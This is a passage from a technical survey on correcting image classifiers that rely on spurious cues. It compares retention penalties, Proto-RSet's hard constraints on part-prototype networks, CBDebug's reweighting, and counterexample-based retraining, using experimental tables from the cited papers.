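The network reached 98 per cent on the test set, as high as a network trained from scratch on clean data. The correction used all the 2s and 3s, about a fifth of the training images, but needed the other digits only for the gradients in the first step. Chilkuri and Eliasmith also tried penalising the squared distance from the old weights, as in the term that Bontempelli and colleagues left out of their final loss. They report that this "does not work" but give no figures. Without a run that used neither penalty nor projection, we can't tell how much the projection contributed to the 98 per cent.

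In another experiment, Chilkuri and Eliasmith tried to make the network forget the swapped labels without teaching it the right ones. They drew a random vector with every component between 0 and 1 to use in place of the gradient in step 2, projected it in the same way, and repeated this until the network did no better than chance on the 2s and 3s. Accuracy on the other digits stayed largely intact.

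This procedure does not target the fault. Because all components of the random vectors are positive, the steps do not average out to zero, and the weights drift steadily from their original values. Performance on the 2s and 3s declines because no stored gradient protects them. Any valid behaviour that the few hundred protected images do not cover would erode in the same way.

The network's confidence changed much less than its accuracy. On the 2s and 3s, the average probability of its top answer fell from 0.98 before the unlearning to 0.78 afterwards. A network with random weights averaged about 0.12, close to the minimum of 0.10 for ten classes. The unlearned network was therefore still quite confident in classifying these digits, although it was wrong about as often as chance would predict. Chilkuri and Eliasmith consider this short of ideal unlearning. The network may still be able to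 tell 2s from 3s internally, but high confidence alone does not establish this, because networks can also be confident about images they have never learned to recognise. Measuring how quickly the swapped labels return under further training would be more informative.

The method needs a lot of memory for large networks, since each stored gradient has as many numbers as the network has weights. Protecting 300 images means storing 6 million numbers for the digit classifier and more than 6 billion for ResNet-50. The protection also weakens as training continues, because the gradients were computed at the network's old weights.

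### Keeping the reasons for a prediction

A network can keep its old answers while switching from the auklet's bill to the sea behind it, so some continual-learning methods preserve explanations.

*Remembering for the Right Reasons* (2021), by Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues, builds on the common practice of storing some old training images and mixing them into later training. With each stored image, the method also saves an explanation, which is a map of the areas that mattered for the network's prediction. Later training penalises differences between this saved map and the current one. The researchers report less forgetting and better explanations when they added this penalty to existing methods. The title recalls *Right for the Right Reasons* by Ross and colleagues, but Ebrahimi and colleagues take their target maps from the earlier network, so nobody has to draw masks, though this also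 means that nobody has approved the reasons being preserved.

*ICICLE*, by Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues, preserves the similarity between part-prototypes and image parts in part-prototype networks. The network learns the 200 bird species in several batches and is not allowed to store old photographs. Each batch gets its own part-prototypes, but all share one backbone. As the backbone changes, a part-prototype that used to match a bill can stop matching it, even if the prototype's own numbers stay the same.

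To counter this, Rymarczyk and colleagues keep a copy of the network from before the new batch and add the penalty

$$\ell_{\mathrm{IR}} = \sum_{i,j}\bigl|\,\mathrm{sim}_{\mathrm{old}}(p,z_{ij})-\mathrm{sim}_{\mathrm{new}}(p,z_{ij})\,\bigr|\;S_{ij}$$

Here sim is the activation of an old part-prototype *p* on the image part at position (*i*, *j*), computed once with the old network and once with the new one. The mask *S* selects the positions with the highest similarity, and the penalty worked best when it selected only one. The images come from the new batch, so the old part-prototypes keep their behaviour on birds they were not made for.

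They considered two stricter penalties, one on changes in the image vectors and one on changes in their distances to the part-prototypes. A penalty on similarities leaves the network more freedom, because the similarity barely changes when a distant vector moves but changes sharply when a close one does. In a test with four batches, where the network knew which batch each test image belonged to, average accuracy was 0.507 with the penalty on vectors, 0.535 with the one on distances and 0.559 with the one on similarities.

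The table compares the full method with others on the same four batches, again with the batch known. Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how much the highlighted area of an old part-prototype still covers the same part of the image after later training. "Old outputs" is learning without forgetting, a method that trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs on the new images.

| What the method holds fixed | Overlap | Accuracy on the first batch | Accuracy on the last batch | Average accuracy |
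|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain fine-tuning) | 0.151 | 0.007 | 0.759 | 0.229 |
| Old outputs | 0.188 | 0.169 | 0.743 | 0.301 |
| Important weights (elastic weight consolidation) | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.602 | 0.445 |
| Similarities (ICICLE) | 0.728 | 0.523 | 0.723 | 0.654 |
| The whole backbone | not listed | 0.806 | 0.455 | 0.560 |

Elastic weight consolidation preserved less than half as much overlap as ICICLE, so protecting important weights is a poor substitute for protecting the matches. A frozen backbone, which cannot drift, retained the first batch best but learned the last one worst. Training on all species together reached 0.858, so even ICICLE lost a good deal by comparison.

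The penalty accounts for most of ICICLE's advantage. Average accuracy was 0.216 without any of the method's additions and 0.559 with the penalty alone. It rose to 0.654 when new part-prototypes also started near image parts that resemble the existing ones. When Rymarczyk and colleagues instead started them from parts unlike any existing part-prototype, many landed on the background.

Explanations with a high overlap are stable but may still be wrong. If a part-prototype matched the sea after the first batch, ICICLE would preserve that match just as it would preserve a match to the bill. It could even spread the fault, because part-prototypes for new species would start close to the sea. The same penalty could help with debugging if it covered only the part-prototypes that a person had accepted, but the ICICLE experiments involved no human corrections.

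### Keeping correct predictions

A new model may make fewer errors overall than the one it replaces but still fail on some images that the old one classified correctly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these cases negative flips. To reduce them, they train the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the images that the old one got right. This weighting makes the training less likely to pass on the old model's mistakes.

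This approach lets the network change which features it uses, which helps in debugging. A corrected network can give the same right answer for an auklet by using the bill instead of the square. Counting negative flips also helps find damage that average accuracy hides. Suppose a correction fixes 50 photographs of albatrosses and breaks 40 photographs of auklets. Accuracy rises, but the 40 flips suggest that the network may have lost something it needs for auklets.

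However, some flips are an acceptable result of a correction. If the old network recognised a blurred auklet only by its square, a network that ignores the square may be unable to recognise the bird. It is therefore fairer to count flips on photographs without squares.

### Keeping the fault along with everything else

A retention method that takes its target from the uncorrected network may preserve the spurious feature along with the valid ones. The two-weight model, with spurious input *s* and valid input *v*, shows how much it matters when the target is taken.

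After ordinary training, the spurious weight *a* is 1 and the valid weight *b* is 0. Suppose we try to correct the model with new data in which *s* is random, while protecting these weights with elastic weight consolidation. In this model, a weight's importance is the average square of its input, which is 1 for *s* and 1.25 for *v*, so the penalty protects the spurious weight almost as strongly as the valid one. With a penalty of (*a* − 1)² + 1.25*b*², the correction stops halfway.

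After a complete correction, the same penalty can keep relapse small when later training returns to data in which *s* always matches the label, provided it holds the model near *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.8.

| Weights that the penalty protects | Later data | Spurious weight *a* | Valid weight *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cue random | 0 | 0.80 |
| Those before the correction | Cue random | 0.50 | 0.40 |
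| None | Cue always matches the label | 1 | 0 |
| Those after the correction | Cue always matches the label | 0.125 | 0.75 |

The other methods carry the same risk in different ways. The next table shows what would happen if someone applied each one to the auklet classifier before correcting it.

| Method | What it holds fixed | How it could preserve the blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Important weights | The weights that detect and use the square count as important |
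| Orthogonal gradient descent | Outputs on chosen examples | The chosen examples include auklets with squares |
| Remembering for the Right Reasons | Saved explanations | The saved maps highlight the square |
| ICICLE | Similarities to part-prototypes | The part-prototype on the square keeps its match |
| Positive-congruent training | Previously correct predictions | Using the square is the easiest way to reproduce the old, confident answers |
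| Remembering loss | Activation on approved patches | An approved patch contains part of a square |

Chilkuri and Eliasmith avoided the problem by leaving all 2s and 3s out of the protected examples. If they had included them, the projection would have blocked changes to the wrong scores. The faulty examples were easy to separate because the fault affected two whole classes. A blue square is harder to separate because every training photograph of the auklet contains one. To protect the auklet's valid features with orthogonal gradient descent, someone would first have to remove the squares from a few photographs.

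Waiting until after the correction to preserve features avoids preserving the fault, but any valid feature the correction damaged will stay damaged. The remembering loss handles this conflict better than the other methods because a person chooses which features to keep, regardless of what else the network relies on at the time. Someone debugging the auklet classifier can save a patch showing the bill during the first inspection, while a part-prototype still matches it, and use that patch in every later round. The patch should be a tight crop of the bill, and the loss should use each example's best match so that it does not pull the other part-prototypes onto the bill.

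## Hard constraints instead of penalties

The forgetting and remembering losses are both penalties, so the network can keep some reliance on the blue square if this lowers the rest of the loss by more than it raises the penalty. A hard constraint prevents this by limiting training to networks that meet the requirement, no matter how much a violation would reduce the error.

Let *f* be the ordinary training loss and *g* the quantity to keep low, such as the highest activation on the forbidden set. The two problems are

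$$\text{constraint:}\ \min_\theta f(\theta)\ \text{ subject to }\ g(\theta)\le\kappa \qquad\qquad \text{penalty:}\ \min_\theta\ f(\theta)+c\,g(\theta)$$

A constraint lets a person choose the level κ directly, whereas a penalty requires them to choose *c*, an exchange rate between *f* and *g*, and they learn only after training what level of *g* results.

Bontempelli and colleagues dropped their original constraint to make optimisation easier, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed penalty is often the wrong choice when a requirement must be met.

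In the two-weight model, a penalty of λ*a*² never brought the spurious weight *a* to exactly zero. A penalty of λ|*a*| does so only if λ is at least as large as the data's pull on the weight. With a noise variance of 0.25, that pull is 0.4, and for smaller λ the weight ends at 1 − 2.5λ. With a variance of 1, the pull is 1, and for smaller λ the weight ends at 1 − λ. A λ of 0.5 therefore removes the spurious weight in the first case but leaves it at 0.5 in the second. The constraint *a* = 0 removes it in both cases and doesn't require knowing the noise variance.

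This model is convex (its loss surface is a single bowl), so a suitable coefficient exists, but a non-convex problem may have none. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, the task is to minimise cos *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is π/6. Minimising cos *x* + *c* sin *x* instead gives π/2 for every *c* below 1, which violates the limit, and 0 for every *c* above 1, which keeps sin *x* far lower than necessary.

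Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 per cent, and the other six raised it to 75 per cent or more. They then used a Lagrangian method, which raises the coefficient during training while the network violates the constraint and lowers it when the network exceeds the requirement. This method reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes. Its accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty coefficient that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked.

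They also concede that a network can satisfy a data-dependent constraint on the training data and violate it on new data. For example, a limit on the activation on stored branches might not hold for a branch that looks different. A constraint on a last-layer weight doesn't have this problem, because a part-prototype with a weight of zero adds nothing to the class scores on any image.

### How Proto-RSet removes a part-prototype

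Proto-RSet, which Donnelly, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, imposes constraints of this kind. It keeps the backbone and the part-prototypes fixed and adjusts only the last layer. Fitting that layer is then a logistic regression, which is convex.

A Rashomon set contains all models of a given type whose loss stays below a chosen limit. To find it, Donnelly and colleagues first compute the last-layer weights *w\** with the lowest training loss. They then approximate the loss of any other weights *w* by

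$$\ell(w)\approx \ell(w^*)+\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. There is no linear term because the gradient is zero at *w\**. The weights whose approximate loss is no higher than a limit θ therefore satisfy

$$(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)\ \le\ 2\,(\theta-\ell(w^*))$$

This set is an ellipsoid centred on *w\**. It is narrowest in the directions where changing the weights raises the loss most. In most experiments, Donnelly and colleagues set θ to 1.1 times the lowest loss.

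To remove part-prototype *j*, the software intersects the ellipsoid with the plane on which *wⱼ* = 0. The result is a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can remove further part-prototypes in the same way. From the formula for the ellipsoid, one can work out that the two intersect exactly when

$$\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{(H^{-1})_{jj}}\ \le\ 2\,(\theta-\ell(w^*))$$

The left side is twice the amount by which removing the part-prototype raises the approximate loss. It is small if the part-prototype had little weight or if others can compensate for its removal. In one bird network, removing one Least Auklet part-prototype raised the weight of another from 5.014 to 9.029.

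The Hessian can be very large. With ten part-prototypes for each of 200 species and a weight from every part-prototype to every species, there are 400,000 weights, and the Hessian takes up 640 gigabytes. Donnelly and colleagues therefore keep only the weight from each part-prototype to its own species, which reduces the Hessian to 16 megabytes. (They give 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, which match the calculation only if the units are bits.) With this restriction, the network can no longer count a gull's features as evidence against an auklet.

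A user can also require a minimum weight for a part-prototype, which is a hard counterpart to the remembering loss. Intersecting the ellipsoid with the half-space for this requirement leaves a shape that is no longer an ellipsoid, so the software applies these requirements after all removals. In tests with up to 100 randomly chosen required part-prototypes, accuracy remained stable.

### What an empty intersection means

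If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every final layer that ignores part-prototype *j* has an approximate loss above θ. Proto-RSet then reports that it cannot remove the part-prototype within this limit. This warns the user before any damage occurs, but the warning may occur because the spurious feature is very useful on the training data.

The table shows the results of the test on the two-weight model with a cue that matches the label in only some of the training data. The loss without the cue is always 0.20.

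| Cue matches the label in | Lowest loss | Limit at 1.1 times | Limit at 1.2 times | Can the cue go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of cases | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.225 | Yes |
| 80% of cases | 0.180 | 0.198 | 0.216 | Only with the looser limit |
| 95% of cases | 0.108 | 0.119 | 0.130 | No |
| All cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The better the cue predicts the training labels, the harder it is to remove, although the model without it is equally good in every row. Donnelly and colleagues loosened the limit to 1.2 when they trained a network on photographs with coloured squares, because they recognised that the training loss had become a less reliable guide.

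The intersection was empty for the skin-lesion classifier that lost so much accuracy with its tenth removal. The ten part-prototypes chosen for removal either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another part-prototype, and Proto-RSet had flagged the last one as impossible to remove. Donnelly and colleagues tested this warning by deleting that one by hand, recomputing the ellipsoid and repeating the other removals, and accuracy fell from 70.4 to 57.9 per cent.

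The drop in test accuracy confirms that the classifier depended on this part-prototype, but not that the prototype matched anything medically relevant. Losing the prototype would also lower test accuracy if it matched a spurious feature shared by the training and test photographs.

The part-prototype was also replaceable. Donnelly and colleagues added 25 random image parts from the training photographs as part-prototypes, nine of which focused mainly on the background. They removed those nine and all ten original targets, and the remaining 27 gave the same test accuracy as the original network. An empty intersection therefore rules out a removal only with the current part-prototypes, and adding more can make it possible.

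### Removing part-prototypes at random

Donnelly and colleagues tested removal on 18 networks, which combined six backbones with collections of bird, car and dog photographs. Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes per network. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen part-prototypes from each network, one at a time, and compared Proto-RSet with several alternatives.

One alternative set the weights of the removed part-prototypes to zero and then retrained the last layer with a penalty on those weights. The penalty did not keep them at zero, so the network still used removed part-prototypes. The sum of the weights' absolute values increased with the number of removals, though this would happen even if each removed part-prototype kept the same small weight. Since the problem is convex, a strong enough penalty should work, but as in the two-weight model, the necessary strength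 depends on the data.

Another alternative, hard removal, deleted the part-prototypes and refitted all the other weights. This also meets the constraint exactly, so an exact zero doesn't require an ellipsoid. Donnelly and colleagues report that hard removal preserved accuracy, as Proto-RSet did, although a caption in the paper names penalised retraining as the only alternative with comparable accuracy. Proto-RSet adds the warning and is faster. It never needed more than a few seconds per removal, whereas retraining the last layer could take orders of magnitude longer.

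Removing part-prototypes at random tests the software more than it tests debugging. Most of the removed part-prototypes were probably not spurious, and a network with many part-prototypes may lose little when any one of them is removed.

### A study with 31 users

In a more realistic test, lay participants corrected the network for 200 bird species. Photographs of half the species were marked with squares, in a different colour for each species. Donnelly and colleagues asked participants to remove every part-prototype that focused entirely on a square. Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers excluded 20 who had found fewer than a tenth of the clear cases or had removed more than two part-prototypes from unmarked photographs.

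The remaining 31 participants removed 80.8 part-prototypes on average, with a standard deviation of 44.6. Donnelly and colleagues identified only 27 clear cases among the network's 1,509 part-prototypes. Many participants must therefore have removed part-prototypes that matched a square only partly or not at all.

Each method then received the removals that each participant had chosen. The table gives means and standard deviations.

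| Method | Computation in minutes | Change in validation accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Weights set to zero, last layer retrained with a penalty | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Weights set to zero, no retraining | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |

ProtoPDebug needed about 45 times as much computation as Proto-RSet. Most of this difference arises because Proto-RSet leaves the backbone unchanged, since penalised retraining of the last layer took only 8.4 minutes. The practical advantage is also smaller when the participants' time is included. They took 33.6 minutes on average to produce a corrected network with Proto-RSet. If they had spent as long inspecting the part-prototypes before a ProtoPDebug run, the whole process would have taken about two hours.

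The average changes in accuracy are too close to favour either method. With 31 participants, ProtoPDebug's average change of +0.8 has a standard error of about 1.9. But ProtoPDebug's results varied far more between runs than Proto-RSet's, and some of its networks became substantially less accurate. Proto-RSet did not improve accuracy either.

The validation photographs had no squares, so these accuracies do not measure whether a correction was complete. To check, Donnelly and colleagues picked a random participant who had found all 27 clear cases and inspected the networks that the two methods produced from this person's feedback.

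ProtoPDebug's network still had 21 part-prototypes that focused mostly on a square, or 6.3 per cent of its total, and Proto-RSet's had seven, or 0.5 per cent. ProtoPDebug left three times as many, but the percentages exaggerate the difference because Proto-RSet's network had more part-prototypes in total (about 1,400 against 330, judging by the percentages).

The participant had not flagged the seven part-prototypes that remained in Proto-RSet's network, so flagging them would remove them as long as the intersection was not empty. The 21 that remained in ProtoPDebug's network were still there after training with a forgetting loss, and flagging them again would only lead to another training run with a penalty.

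The comparison may have disadvantaged ProtoPDebug in several ways. ProtoPDebug received all the feedback in a single run, although Bontempelli and colleagues designed it for repeated rounds. The network started with 14 part-prototypes per species, and the forgetting loss pushes only the worst one in each class at a time. Donnelly and colleagues also timed each run up to its highest validation accuracy, which the network may reach before the forgetting loss has dealt with every square. Even without these problems, feedback from a single participant would be little evidence.

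All these results come from Proto-RSet's own developers, who include Chen, the first author of the original part-prototype network, and Barnett, who developed the competing debugger IAIA-BL. The paper passed peer review for CVPR 2025, a major computer vision conference, but no independent group seems to have repeated the comparison.

### What the guarantee covers

Proto-RSet guarantees zero weight for the part-prototypes a user has named. Its performance guarantee is weaker because it concerns training loss and relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate far from *w\**. Neither guarantee covers the spurious feature itself.

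Suppose two auklet part-prototypes match the blue square almost equally well, each with a weight of 3. The class scores then depend almost entirely on the sum of the two weights. If the user removes one, the best new last layer gives the other a weight of about 6, and the network relies on the square as much as before. The loss hardly changes, so there is no warning. Such shifts do happen. In the Least Auklet network, one part-prototype's weight nearly doubled after another was removed, though nothing indicates that either was spurious.

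ProtoPDebug's forgetting loss, by contrast, acts on any part-prototype of the class that comes close to a forbidden example, even one that nobody has noticed, but it doesn't guarantee a result. One could combine the two methods by measuring every part-prototype's activation on the forbidden set and then using Proto-RSet to remove those above a threshold. This would still miss squares whose vectors differ from the stored ones.

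Finding all the relevant part-prototypes by eye is hard. The usual explanation of a prediction shows the part-prototypes that contributed most to it. Soria, Chihani and colleagues find in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that such explanations can mislead. A user who checks only the top few may miss several weaker part-prototypes that together represent the square.

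Removal also works poorly for a part-prototype that responds to both the square and the auklet's bill, because it discards the bill too. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, a method for splitting such part-prototypes. It duplicates the part-prototype and freezes the rest of the network. The user sorts some of the matching image parts into two groups, and training then ties each copy to one group. The method still uses a loss, but the term that keeps both copies from responding to other image parts stops acting once their activation is below about 0.095, so it sets a threshold, as a constraint does.

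Michalski and colleagues designed the method to make explanations clearer and report that it did not reduce accuracy. It could also help with debugging by separating the square from the bill so that Proto-RSet can remove only the square.

Changing only a small part of a model can limit side effects in other designs too. In *Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices* (2025), users correct an image classifier by updating the stored vectors that represent whole classes. On food photographs, one labelled example per class corrected 51.1 per cent of the errors, and only 0.018 per cent of the previously corrected images became wrong again. These corrections address wrong answers, but a classifier can also give the right answer because of a spurious feature.

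By contrast, *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) reports an attempt to correct a handwritten-digit classifier by retraining it on images selected to exclude one problematic prototype. In the second round, a different prototype appeared that made the network confuse 2s and 7s more often.

Proto-RSet avoids this risk only while the backbone and the part-prototypes stay fixed. Once later fine-tuning changes them, the old ellipsoid can no longer be used, because *w\** and *H* were both computed from the earlier activations. A part-prototype that moves onto the square also keeps its weight. The user would have to inspect all the part-prototypes again and recompute the set before removing any.

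## Reweighted data and counterexamples

Penalties and constraints discourage the network from using the blue square, but using it still lowers the loss on the training data. The alternative is to change the data so that using the cue no longer lowers the loss. One can give some training examples more weight than others, or add examples in which the cue appears with the wrong class. In the two-weight model, data in which the cue appears at random drive the spurious weight to zero without any penalty.

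### Weighting the four cells

The Waterbirds training set shows how weighting works. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, list how many of its 4,795 images fall into each combination of bird and background. To make the two independent, each image with cue *c* and class *y* gets the weight

$$w(c,y)=\frac{p(c)\,p(y)}{p(c,y)}$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if cue and class were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. For example, 1,113 images show waterbirds and 3,554 have a land background. If bird type and background were independent, about 825 images would show a waterbird on land. Only 56 do, so each gets a weight of 14.7. The table gives the number of images in each cell, the weighted count, and the weight.

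| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 → 2,729 (weight 0.78) | 184 → 953 (weight 5.18) |
| Waterbird | 56 → 825 (weight 14.73) | 1,057 → 288 (weight 0.27) |

Before weighting, 95 per cent of landbirds and 5 per cent of waterbirds appear against a land background. After weighting, 74 per cent of each do, so the background no longer helps to predict the type of bird.

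Weighting needs at least a few images in every cell. If the 56 waterbirds on land were missing, the only way to make bird and background independent would be to give every image with a land background a weight of zero. That would discard 3,498 images and leave 184 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds, all on water. The auklet data are worse because two cells are empty. Every auklet has a blue square and no other bird does. Dropping the marked images removes every auklet, and dropping the unmarked ones removes every other species, so no set of weights can help. *Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2019) presents a method for estimating such weights in studies of cause and effect. The method assumes that no cell is empty, an assumption the paper calls positivity.

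Nearly empty cells are also a problem, because a large network can memorise the few examples in them. For example, after weighting, 56 photographs make up three quarters of the waterbird class. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but for most ratios the effect had vanished after 1,000 epochs. The weights control how a network trades errors on one image against errors on another, and a network that classifies every training image correctly no longer has to make that trade. Penalising large network parameters restored part of the effect.

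Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, but weights on combinations of class and cue seem to have the same weakness. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that these weights work well only if training stops early enough. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes a collapse on CelebA during long runs with class-balanced weights and attributes it to overfitting on the rarest combination. A correction by weighting can therefore fade during the run that applies it. Discarding images until all combinations are the same size avoids extreme weights, but it would leave only 224 images in Waterbirds.

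### From marked concepts to weights

The calculation above requires knowing the background of every image. CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's tool, estimates this from a user's feedback on a concept bottleneck model. Such a model computes activations for a list of concepts that people can interpret, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", then predicts the class from these activations with a simple final layer. Enouen and Galhotra include part-prototype networks in this family, since concepts can be image patches as well as words.

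The user first marks the spurious concepts, and the software removes them from the final layer. Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why removal alone can fail. The remaining concepts may partly encode the removed ones. For example, a concept for a bird's legs might also respond to the water around them. And if the model relied heavily on the removed concepts, the remaining ones may not be enough for it to classify well. Bontempelli and colleagues raise the same objection to freezing the remaining part-prototypes.

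CBDebug therefore retrains the model. It first records how strongly each training image activates the marked concepts, and uses these activations as approximate labels for the cue. It then estimates the weights by permutation weighting, the method of Arbour and colleagues. The software pairs each image's activations with its class and makes a copy of the pairs with the classes shuffled, which breaks any link between the two. A classifier learns to tell shuffled pairs from original ones. If it gives a pair the probability η of being shuffled, the weight is

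$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

With perfect knowledge of the backgrounds, this method gives the same weights as the four-cell table. The shuffled copy would contain about 825 waterbirds on land and the original contains 56, so η is 825/881, or 0.936, and *u* is 14.7. But the method also works with many activations at once, without anyone having to sort them into cells.

The estimated weights are less extreme than the exact ones. For one randomly chosen user, they averaged 7.1 for waterbirds on land, 2.9 for landbirds on water, 1.1 for landbirds on land and 0.6 for waterbirds on water. Applying these averages to the counts in the table lowers the correlation between bird and background from 0.87 to about 0.47. Some correlation probably remains because the activations measure the background too imprecisely.

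To reduce the correlation further, CBDebug alters low-weight images, in which cue and class usually agree. It pastes in patches of a marked concept, or blends the image with a picture of one, and keeps the class label. For example, it might paste a patch of bamboo into an image of a waterbird on a lake. This can put images into an empty cell, which reweighting cannot do. However, the software picks the marked concept at random, so it could just as well paste a patch of water into the lake image.

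### How well CBDebug worked

Enouen and Galhotra debugged two kinds of model on Waterbirds and MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which indoor or outdoor surroundings are the cue. They fine-tuned all of PIP-Net, a part-prototype network whose concepts are image patches. For Post-hoc CBM, which uses written concepts, they retrained only the final layer. Six computer science students gave the feedback. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst of the four cells, with standard deviations. "Ordinary retraining" means removal followed by fine-tuning on the unweighted data.

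| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Removal only | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Ordinary retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 52.4 ± 1.4 | not applicable | not applicable |
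| Weights only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
| Altered images only | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
| CBDebug (both) | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

CBDebug has the highest mean in three of the four columns. The largest gain, 26 percentage points, is also the least certain, because results for that model varied greatly between sessions. The weights alone did at least as well on that model. Removal hurt Post-hoc CBM's performance badly, which fits the second reason for its failure. Post-hoc CBM used only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, so it had fewer left to use after removal.

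ProtoPDebug did not improve on the original model, although it had worked well on coloured squares. Natural backgrounds vary much more than squares, and Bontempelli and colleagues had designed the forgetting loss for a different kind of part-prototype network. Enouen and Galhotra don't report how strong the loss was in their runs, and a weak loss could have had little effect.

They then used a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, instead of the students to judge the written concepts, which let them add two larger tests. On CelebA, where gender is the cue for hair colour, accuracy on the worst cell rose from 8.7 to 51.3 per cent, compared with 22.2 for ordinary retraining, while average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7. On ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images with seven spurious features such as rulers and ink marks, they measured how well the model ranked malignant lesions above benign ones.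 The score rose from 39.3 to 58.0, but guessing would score 50 and the standard deviation was 11.6.

Unlike ProtoPDebug, CBDebug can't forbid a concept for one class only, because it treats every marked concept as spurious for the whole task.

### Adding examples that contradict the cue

If a cell is empty, one can create images to fill it. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) presents an early tool for this, CAIPI. The user marks the parts of an example that the classifier wrongly treats as relevant, and the tool adds copies with the same label in which those parts are randomized, altered or replaced with parts from other examples of the same class. An auklet with its square painted over would be one such counterexample, and an albatross with a square pasted on would fill the other empty cell.

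Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, measured how many counterexamples a correction needs. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and then continued with a faint 4 by 4 pixel marker in the corner of every automobile image. To test for reliance on the marker, they used 9,000 test images of other classes and defined shortcut sensitivity as

$$S=\Pr\bigl[f(x\text{ with marker})\neq f(x\text{ without marker})\bigr]$$

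*S* is the share of predictions that change when someone adds the marker. It was 0.335 for the network trained with markers and 0.012 for the same network before that training. *S* counts any change of prediction, even from "cat" to "dog", so it measures the marker's overall influence and not only how often the marker changes a prediction to "automobile". It can't detect substitution, because it tests only that marker.

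The correction used 10, 50 or 200 images. About half were marked images of other classes with their true labels, and the rest were automobiles without the marker, so they covered both combinations of class and marker that had no examples. A matched control used the same images and labels but left the marker off the other classes. A second control used random images, and a third had no update. Each update ran for five epochs and mixed in 5,000 other training images per epoch. The table gives the sensitivity after the update, calculated by subtracting the reported average reductions from 0.335.

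| Images added | Counterexamples | Same images without markers | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 | 0.254 |

The fall to about 0.101 therefore came from the budget of 50, which Zhang and colleagues had chosen in advance for their main comparison. Roughly 25 marked images removed about 70 per cent of the sensitivity, and accuracy on unmarked automobiles rose from 48.3 to 80.5 per cent. More than a third of the reduction also occurred in the matched control, so the counterexamples themselves account for a fall of 0.146. The advantage over the control appeared in all five starting networks. Even with 200 images, however, the sensitivity was still almost five times that of the clean network.

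The researchers had planted the marker, so they knew which cue to contradict. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the classifier's errors to find the cue. A generative model alters a training image until the classifier changes its prediction. If the classifier uses gender to predict hair colour, a picture of a blond woman may turn into one of a blond man. A teacher, either a person or a program, confirms that the hair is still blond, and the picture is added to the training data with its original label.

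Bender and colleagues compared methods by their average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue, using 1,000 training images in which the cue was strongly correlated with the class. On portraits where a copyright tag was correlated with smiling, their method raised average accuracy from 51.3 to 79.6 per cent, while retraining the last layer on reweighted data reached only 53.0. On tissue samples from different hospitals, their method reached 78.7 per cent, but another method, which penalises reliance on the cue inside the network, reached 81.3. The other methods received perfect labels for the cue, which Bender and colleagues' method doesn't need. Their method also worked when the cue matched the class in every training image, so that there were no counterexamples to give more weight.

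However, the teacher in most of these experiments was very well informed, because it was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Only a test on synthetic squares used a human teacher. In that test, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance when the teacher answered at random, so adding generated images without reliable labels can seriously harm the classifier.

### Later training on unweighted data

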